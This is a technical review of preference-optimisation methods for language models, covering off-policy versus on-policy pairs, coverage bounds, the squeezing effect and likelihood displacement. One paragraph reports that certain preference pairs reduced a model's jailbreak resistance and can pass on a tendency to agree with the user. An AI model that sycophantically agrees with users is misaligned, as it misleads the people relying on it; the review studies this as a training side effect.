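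Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a vector of parameters and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector. Training moves the student along the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's. Because the better teacher's vector is closer to the true vector, this difference points partly toward the true vector, even if the student is more accurate than both teachers. The teachers' errors add noise, but in high dimensions this noise is usually nearly unrelated to the student's errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help. The expected gain shrinks as the student gets better.

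Both studies started from the same checkpoint, so the policy doesn't explain their different conclusions. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the rating gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The chosen answer's quality mattered when it was well below the student's level, but much less once it reached that level.

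*What Matters in Data for DPO?* may cover a different part of the same curve. Its gaps were probably already large enough that widening them added little. Better chosen answers still helped, perhaps because many UltraFeedback answers come from older models that may write worse than Tülu. This is only a plausible explanation, since the two teams used different scoring scales. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because AlpacaEval 2, which showed the largest effect of chosen quality, is only one of the 11 benchmarks in the other team's average.

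Stronger answers did not always help. Tülu got worse with only two Qwen pairings, those that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training made Tülu less likely to produce rejected answers that were much better than its own. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made a reasoning model from the Allen Institute worse, but the same answers became useful for DPO when the developers paired them with much poorer ones.

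### Unwanted differences within a pair

A pair also teaches differences that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how badly this can go when the same two models write every pair. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that sees only this feature can then identify the chosen answer with accuracy

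$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, a shortcut that tells chosen from rejected responses by their bold text is 75% accurate, and more prompts won't reduce that accuracy. With many generators and a judge that looks only at quality, the model that uses more bold text is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the shortcut becomes less reliable.

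Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, kept the prompts, and regenerated the answers using one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data, which used many generators and a judge, raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average across the model pairs tested. Yet models trained on single-pair data ranked answer pairs correctly about 27% more often, which suggests that they were learning something easier than quality. A classifier that saw only formatting could separate chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems with a score of 83% for one model pair and 100% for another, where 50% is chance.

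Differences in answer length may explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. Qwen3-4B's chosen answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's rejected ones in 82% of pairs, while in the best dataset from Geng and colleagues the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average. But length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and also performed poorly.

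When Curci and colleagues used nine generators, still without a judge, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B. Mistral-7B did not benefit on average, and the results stayed well below those from judged data. For policies of one or two billion parameters, these results are more direct evidence than the Tülu experiments, and they suggest that a gap in model size is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

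Some of the unwanted differences affect safety. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than the 1.5B version, averaging 57.6 against 71.1. After Tülu was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers, its score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that pairs of this kind can also pass on a tendency to agree with the user, even when the data are neutral.

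### How resampling changes the comparison

All of these datasets stay fixed during training. With resampling, a policy that gives good answers 1% of the time might reach 5% after one round. The chance that five new samples include at least one good answer would then rise from 4.9% to 22.6%. This possible improvement is the strongest reason to doubt that on-policy data are inherently weak.

In the theorem by Kim, Yun and colleagues, the number of pairs a learner needs also depends on coverage, meaning how well the sampled answers represent those the ideal policy would give. They measure coverage by a number $C$, which is large when coverage is poor. They represent each answer by a list of features and take the ratio of how much those features vary under the ideal policy to how much they vary under the sampling policy. $C$ is the largest value of this ratio in any direction of feature space,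 across all sampling policies within a distance $R$ of the ideal one. For a single sampling policy, the ratio can't exceed the largest factor by which any answer is more likely under the ideal policy than under the sampling policy. If the ideal policy gives some answer half the time and the sampling policy gives it once in a thousand, that factor is at least 500.

With coverage included, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, a learner needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ static pairs in the worst case, or about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ resampled pairs. Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner needs $100C$ static pairs or $2.3C$ resampled pairs, a ratio of about 43. If $C$ is 10,000, that is a million static pairs or about 23,000 resampled ones.

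The logarithmic rate applies only while poor coverage is the main obstacle. The resampling learner also needs at least about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. With $R=9$, this minimum is 8,100 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, too small to matter in the example. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 810,000, far more than the 46,000 that $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ would give. Resampling still has a large advantage, because the static learner would need 100 million pairs at that error. But from there, halving the resampling learner's error takes four times as many pairs.

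The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy adjusts the reference model's probabilities through a linear function of known features, and that some policy of this form is ideal. It also assumes that the ideal policy's answers vary in every feature direction, and that $C$ grows in a regular way with distance from the ideal policy. Every batch must contain at least on the order of $C$ pairs.

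The required batch size is the serious limitation for weak models. The first batch comes from the original weak policy, and resampling improves coverage only after the policy has learned from that batch. If $C$ is a million, the guarantee requires a first batch of about a million pairs. A weak policy may still improve with smaller batches, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments show a real but much smaller advantage for new samples. Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 31.97% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over static pairs raised it to 41.26%, and three rounds with new samples raised it to 45.44%. In a summarisation test, Pythia-1.4B stopped improving after one pass over static pairs and then got worse, but it kept improving with resampling. So even a small model can learn from its own answers, at least on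 a narrow task for which it has already had SFT and when a larger reward model judges the answers.

The lower bound of $C/\varepsilon^2$ applies to static pairs from the starting policy. If another model wrote the answers, that model's coverage number replaces $C$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, static pairs from a model with a coverage number 43 times smaller would have about the same bound as resampled pairs from the policy, and a model with still better coverage could do better. The comparison is rough because the bound for static data is a minimum, and a real learner may need more.

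A stronger model doesn't necessarily have better coverage, though. The ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities adjusted for reward, so its answers still resemble the reference model's in many ways. A stronger model may write excellent answers in a style that the ideal policy would rarely use, and seldom write the modestly improved answers that have high probability under the ideal policy.

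## Why training on off-policy pairs can become unstable

A policy can learn a lot from a stronger model's answers, but training on them can be unstable in at least four senses. The gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, can be very large or vary erratically from batch to batch. The chosen answer can become less likely even though the training was meant to favour it, a problem called likelihood displacement. Probability can collapse onto a few outputs, so that the model repeats itself. Benchmark scores can also fall.

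These problems don't always occur together. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), a modified loss made likelihood displacement less severe, but the resulting models were only slightly better than DPO's at coding, worse at science questions and about equal elsewhere. Some remedies lower scores. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers reduced DPO's scores on two measures from 9.37 and 16.77 to 4.25 and 8.45. A model can also lose other abilities while the likelihood of the chosen answers stays stable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added SFT term kept the chosen answer's implicit reward within 0.1 of zero while the rejected answer's fell by 14.2, but the model still got worse at tasks it had not trained on.

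### How much weight each pair gets

Both losses have the form $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ measures how well the policy separates the two answers. The derivative of this expression with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. For DPO, $z=\beta(D_\pi-D_{\text{ref}})$, where $D_\pi$ is the log-probability margin under the policy and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin under the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so only $D_\pi$ contributes to the gradient:

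$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(D_{\text{ref}}-D_\pi)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the pair's weight. The two models start out identical, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, however unlikely the policy is to write either answer. The weight falls as the policy learns the pair. It rises if the policy gets worse at the pair, but it can't exceed 1, twice its starting value.

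For SimPO, let $m$ be the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta m)\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

This weight depends on the raw margin from the start, but only weakly for the pairs that matter here. With $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, a pair with average log-probabilities of −0.50 for the chosen answer and −0.52 for the rejected one has a weight of 0.943. If the chosen answer is less likely under the model, with averages of −0.9 for the chosen answer and −0.6 for the rejected one, the weight is 0.998, or about 6% more. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a pair with equal averages has a weight of 0.73, and a pair with −2.0 for the chosen answer and −0.6 for the rejected one has a weight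 of 0.98, or about a third more.

Pair weights alone therefore can't make off-policy pairs dominate the early updates. The weights can differ more later, when pairs the policy has already learned lose most of their weight. A large log-probability margin is thus only weak evidence of a large gradient, which matters for the margins measured in the ReAlign experiments. Any larger effect of off-policy data must come from the bracketed terms.

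### Why unlikely tokens have larger gradients

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. At each position, the network gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_i$. If the answer has token $s$ at this position, the gradient of that token's log-probability is $1-p_s$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of every other token $i$.

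With a vocabulary of two tokens, the length of this gradient is $\sqrt2\,(1-p_s)$, which is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.40 for one with probability 0.01. In the earlier example of 200-token answers, a typical token had a probability of 55% in the policy's own answers and 14% in the foreign ones. The gradient lengths are then 0.64 and 1.22, so a typical foreign token has nearly twice the effect on the logits.

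The gradient can never be longer than $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), however large the vocabulary, which weakens a common argument about DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) and *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) differentiate the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability. This gives a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But a network changes probabilities through its logits, and the derivative of the softmax contains a factor that cancels this one. An appendix to *3D-Properties* acknowledges that the token-level gradients of the chosen and rejected answers are similar in size, and that DPO may not cause numerical instability at a single token.

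Measurements in real networks show that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured each token's gradient while training Llama-3-8B. Most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones, and the size of the gradient was strongly correlated with how improbable the token was. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning.

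Some reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), limit this effect. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. Unlike DPO and SimPO, it also clips its updates, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), unlikely tokens had the larger gradients when the data were nearly on-policy. As the data became more off-policy, clipping removed most of their contribution, and likely tokens dominated.

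A large gradient isn't necessarily harmful, though. Yoon and colleagues trained with SimPO on only the tokens that were less likely than the average for their answer. This gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than training on every token, perhaps because choices in an answer, such as which number to give, often fall on unlikely tokens. Weakening the penalties on unlikely tokens can also destabilise training. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), restricting these penalties made the model's outputs more random and led training to collapse.

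### The squeezing effect

Penalising an unlikely token can also change the probabilities of tokens that do not appear in the training data. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to three possible next tokens, and training penalises the third. A step of size 1 lowers the third token's logit by 0.99 and raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.70 and 0.29.

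| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| After a step against the third | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| After a step against the first | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.011 |
| After a step towards the second and against the third | 0.469 | 0.528 | 0.002 |

The step against the third token reduces the second token's probability by about a quarter, although the data contain no evidence against it. The first token gains 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the second token and only 0.008 from the penalised third token. By contrast, a step against the first token makes both of the others more likely.

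Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a squeezing effect, in which penalising one output raises the probability of the most likely alternative. He shows that, in a simplified model in which only the final layer learns, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of the most likely other output. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few outputs and when the penalised output is very unlikely. The second condition matters for off-policy data because a rejected answer that the policy did not generate contains more tokens that the policy is very unlikely to produce.

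Some papers, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. Distinguishing them is more useful, because likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability and squeezing is one possible cause of it.

Preference training never applies a penalty alone, since each pair also has a chosen answer. When both answers have the same preceding text, the side effects cancel, as in the last row of the table. The second token's logit rises by 1, the third's falls by 1, and the first's doesn't change. But two answers have the same preceding text only up to and including the first token where they differ. With "It is Canberra." and "Sydney.", the side effects cancel at the first token. After that, the chosen answer can't offset the side effects of the penalty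 on the full stop after "Sydney", because none of its tokens follow "Sydney".

If two answers start with the same tokens, DPO's gradients for those tokens cancel completely, as *TAB-PO* (2026) points out, so only the tokens from the first difference onwards affect the update. SimPO divides each answer's gradient by that answer's length, so the gradients for the shared tokens cancel completely only if the answers are equally long.

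Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs despite these partial cancellations by training a small model on random sequences. The model had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each token from the previous one. Its distributions became flatter when he only raised the probability of the positive sequences, but more peaked when he also penalised negative sequences of the same length. Each positive example raised probability in a different small region, while the penalties kept moving probability towards whichever tokens were already likely.

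### What happens to a whole language model

Ren then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with human preferences. During training, he tracked the probability of many kinds of answers, including some that were not in the data. After prolonged DPO, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Random sentences also lost probability, much faster than under SFT with the same learning rate.

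To find where the probability went, he recorded the policy's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. The sequence of these tokens became steadily more probable, even though it may not form a sensible answer. This is strong evidence for squeezing, because the probability of everything else he tracked was falling. It could also explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat the same phrases.

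The account suggests that on-policy data help because the policy already assigns fairly high probability to the rejected answers. Ren's remedy recreates this condition by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate against ordinary SFT, judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
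|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The method is risky when the rejected answers are harmful rather than just weaker, because it first trains the model to write them. Ren suggests instead fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable answers, which might make the rejected ones more likely without training on them directly.

### Weakening the penalty on unlikely answers

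Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, change the loss instead of the starting model. They multiply the rejected answer's log-probability gain in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. A policy's own answer with an average log-probability of −0.6 has $s=0.55$ and a gate of almost exactly 1, so DPO treats it as usual. A foreign answer at −2.0 has $s=0.14$ and a gate of 0.85. If training lowers both by 0.5 per token, the first gate hardly changes, but the second drops to 0.29. The foreign answer is close to the range where the gate weakens the penalty before training has even begun.

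They trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH and measured how log-probabilities changed compared with the SFT model.

| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

A drop of 11.9 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, yet DPO had the largest gain in margin of the three. The margin is therefore a poor measure of training progress. Ren's remedy reduced the damage to unrelated answers but did not help the chosen ones. This doesn't contradict his win rates, since a model can write better answers while its probability for one particular answer falls.

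Since the gate acts only when the rejected answer is improbable, the improvement supports the claim that penalties on improbable answers cause much of the damage. The damage varies a lot between models, though. On the same dataset, DPO lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi also trained for five or six passes over the data, when a single pass is common, so a typical run may cause less damage. The evidence that the gate improves actual answers is weak. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

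Gradient clipping, a standard protection against erratic updates, does not reliably prevent squeezing. It only scales down gradients above a certain size, while squeezing depends on how improbable the penalised answer is and can happen without an unusually large gradient. Other remedies reweight off-policy pairs or mix them with pairs generated by the policy.

### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

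Besides squeezing, the form of DPO's loss can also explain likelihood displacement. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' gains, so the policy can reduce it by making the rejected answer much less likely, even if the chosen answer also becomes less likely. In Cho and colleagues' example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. If the chosen answer's probability halves to 20% and the rejected answer's falls to 0.01%, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.43 with $\beta=0.1$.

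Bounded-DPO, one proposed remedy, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The reference model's share is fixed, so pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero soon stops reducing the loss. When training on a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the chosen answer's probability can't fall below a fixed fraction of its starting value. Adding an SFT loss is simpler but hard to balance. With $\beta=0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term's gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability is at least ten times as large as the DPO term's.

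Another explanation for the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood applies even to on-policy data. If answers come from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. This limits only the average over everything the reference model writes, so the chosen answers can still become more likely if the others become sufficiently less likely. The limit also doesn't apply to answers from another source. Some work reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from this formula that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answer less likely. The formula does suggest that a fall is more likely when the chosen answers are typical of the reference model.

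### Four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers

A 2024 experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how these effects interact, although the models are now old. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths problems. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected answers came from an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The scores below are the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two maths tests. The last two columns give the change in average log-probability per token.

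| Chosen | Rejected | Score, 13B | Score, 33B | Chosen answers, 33B | Rejected answers, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% | – | – |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% | +0.057 | −0.078 |

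For both models, fully on-policy pairs gave the best score and were the only pairs for which the chosen answers became less likely. Likelihood displacement therefore can't explain why the other combinations did worse here. Yan and colleagues instead point to the rejected answers, whose probability fell least with on-policy data. Their explanation fits the 13B results, where both combinations with off-policy rejected answers scored below the untrained model. It fits the 33B results less well, because the fully off-policy pairs scored within a point of the fully on-policy ones.

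On MATH, the source of the training problems, all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers raised the 33B model's score above its initial 25.7%. On SuperCLUE-Math, which was outside the training data, the two combinations that paired an on-policy answer with an off-policy one lowered the score from 79.5% to 72.2% and 74.8%, while the other two raised it slightly to 80.2%. This suggests that the damage came less from using off-policy answers than from pairing answers from very different sources, which gives the policy more irrelevant differences to learn.

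The comparison has two further weaknesses. The off-policy rejected answers came from a weak model, so their quality changed along with their source. The "on-policy" answers for the 13B model came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write similarly, but these answers had an average log-probability of about −0.92 under the 13B model and −0.36 under the 33B model. The larger gap between on-policy and off-policy data for the 13B model therefore doesn't come from a clean comparison.

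Yan and colleagues also disagree with Ren about where the lost probability goes. They argue that it spreads over answers outside the dataset, as it did in their toy model, which had only ten possible answers. Ren's measurements are more convincing for real language models, where random sentences lost probability and the most likely tokens gained it.

### When DPO stops training a pair too early

DPO can also train some off-policy pairs too little. Suppose a stronger model wrote the chosen answer and the policy wrote the rejected one, and the reference model's margin (the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one) is −80. If training raises the policy's margin to −20, the policy is still about 485 million times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one. But with $\beta=0.1$, the pair's weight is now $\sigma(0.1\times(-80+20))=\sigma(-6)\approx0.0025$,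 about 1/200 of its initial value.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. It can affect any pair in which the reference model prefers the rejected answer. They found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were of this kind, even when the reference model was a Llama-3-8B already trained with SimPO. In some of these pairs, the rejected answer may score higher only because it is shorter, since the comparison uses total log-probabilities.

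The HyPO method replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative, which would make the weight 0.88 in the example above. With the same starting model and settings, HyPO increased the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer was more likely from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. The complete method also uses a better reference model and an additional target margin, and it raised a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 34.7%. These two additions account for almost half of the average gain over DPO. Wrong labels do more harm under HyPO, because it gives more weight to the pairs where the reference model disagrees with the label.

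Because SimPO has no reference model, it keeps a high weight on such a pair until the policy prefers the chosen answer by a large enough margin. This lets the policy learn more from the pair, but it also gives training more time to lower the rejected answer's probability into the range where squeezing is strongest.

### Likelihood displacement with fresh samples

Even sampling new answers from the current policy doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO on maths problems with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each problem, they sampled eight answers, made one update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. They reset the model before the next problem so earlier updates could not affect the result. Some correct answers became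 only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. With a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of correct answers fell on a significant share of the problems.

When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong answers, the correct ones gained much more probability on many problems. But average performance on maths benchmarks fell by 1.3%, so the penalties were useful overall. The problems with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the correct result in the wrong format. Penalising every token of such an answer penalises reasoning needed for correct answers. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens in that reasoning improved results for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

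*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several studies of DPO also attribute likelihood displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers, though they measure similarity in different ways. This effect is strongest when the two answers closely resemble each other, whereas squeezing is strongest when the policy assigns the rejected answer a very low probability. Moving both answers closer to what the policy already writes can therefore reduce squeezing but worsen the displacement caused by similarity.

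## Which data works better, and what mixing achieves

In 2024, comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data reached conflicting conclusions. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues) and *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) found on-policy data better. Ivison and colleagues found only a small advantage for PPO, which trains on the policy's own samples, over DPO on fixed datasets. Some of these comparisons changed the algorithm along with the data, so two later studies kept the loss fixed and varied only the source of the answers.

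### Two rounds of DPO on three models

Sun and colleagues chose three models that had received different amounts of training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through SFT and RLHF. Zephyr-7B had only had SFT, on the UltraChat conversation dataset. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no fine-tuning, so they first gave it one pass of SFT on UltraChat.

Each model then went through two rounds of DPO on about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In an off-policy round, it trained on the dataset's own pairs, while in an on-policy round the current model wrote two new answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, so a difference between judges can't explain the results. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

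| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | – | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

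In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from the dataset's, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the dataset's answers as from its own. After an off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained more from its own answers (12.51 points) than from the dataset's (3.00). With one round of each kind, Zephyr reached 33.28 if the off-policy round came first, but only 22.22 if it came second.

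Phi-2 did better with off-policy pairs every time, but by less than two points. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so these results are weak evidence on their own. A later test with Qwen2.5-1.5B is more convincing. Two off-policy rounds raised the model's win rate from 5.41% to 9.27%, while two on-policy rounds raised it only to 5.75%.

The second off-policy round apparently reuses the pairs from the first, which makes off-policy data look worse than it is. Llama gained 0.10 points when trained on the dataset a second time, but 2.32 when first trained on it after an on-policy round. Zephyr gained 3.00 and 8.52 points, respectively. Repetition doesn't fully explain the weaker off-policy results, though, since Llama gained 10.48 points from a second on-policy round.

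### The two-stage hypothesis

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy's samples rarely include the kind of answer the judge rewards, so the policy needs diverse pairs to learn what such answers look like. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the policy already produces them fairly often and benefits most from high-quality pairs.

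To check that these properties matter, rather than which model wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These answers are off-policy for Zephyr, but they are better than those in UltraFeedback, and the two answers in each pair are more alike.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr after SFT (8.12) | Zephyr after an UltraFeedback round (20.77) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.77 | 23.77 |
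| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.53 | 29.32 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.70 | 33.28 |

Llama's pairs had much the same effect as Zephyr's own, especially in the first round. This is good evidence that origin alone doesn't decide which data works better, but weaker evidence that diversity does. The two answers in an UltraFeedback pair probably also differ more in quality, which could explain the results in the first column without diversity. In the second column, Llama's pairs also had the advantage of being new to Zephyr.

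On-policy pairs can also be selected for a large gap in reward. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) sampled 64 answers per prompt, then paired the one with the highest reward, as the chosen answer, with a rejected answer whose reward was about two standard deviations below the average. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the two rewards are more than four standard deviations apart, a much larger gap than between two random samples.

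According to one judge, a multilingual model of 3 billion parameters trained on such pairs beat its starting version in all seven languages tested, with win rates of 55.5% to 66.3%. A second judge put the win rates between 47.4% and 54.9%. The model's scores on tests of reading and knowledge changed by at most 0.6 points. A small model can therefore learn something from its own answers if there are enough of them and the reward model is good. But this one had already been through post-training, so it may have been more like Llama than Phi-2. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also report that off-policy answers reduced the benefit, but the off-policy answers for their 9B model came from a 3B one, so this is weak evidence about the effect of answers from a stronger model.

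### Does the hypothesis predict anything?

At first, Sun and colleagues assigned each model to a stage by which data had worked better, which only redescribes the results. They then proposed a test to run before training. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares each of two answers from the current policy with each of two from the dataset. If the dataset's answers win more often, the policy is in the first stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise it should train on its own answers. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO.

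The theory behind it imagines an ideal text source $\pi_G$ that agrees with the judge:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that $\pi_G$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The better source of training data is then the one whose ranking of answers by probability is closer to $\pi_G$'s. Nobody can compute the probabilities for UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 models, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other's. A source's ranking then matches the judge's exactly when its own answer wins, so they can measure agreement by counting wins. Their probability comparisons showed that the assumption holds for the policy in most cases, but they couldn't check it for the dataset.

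The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy's own answers won. Above 0.5, the test recommends on-policy data.

| Model | After SFT | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

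(A caption in the paper defines the score the other way round, but that fits neither the algorithm nor the results.)

The test picked the better data in 14 of these 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round. It recommended more on-policy data, but the dataset's pairs added 8.52 points and Zephyr's own added only 5.46. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of a separate set of comparisons with the dataset's answers. But the test was also meant to measure which answers were better, so this explanation depends on trusting the separate comparisons over the test.

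With SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, the test was right in eight of nine cases, though one of the eight was nearly a tie. It was badly wrong in the ninth, where it indicated on-policy data for Llama after an off-policy round, and Llama's win rate then fell from 28.88 to 12.66.

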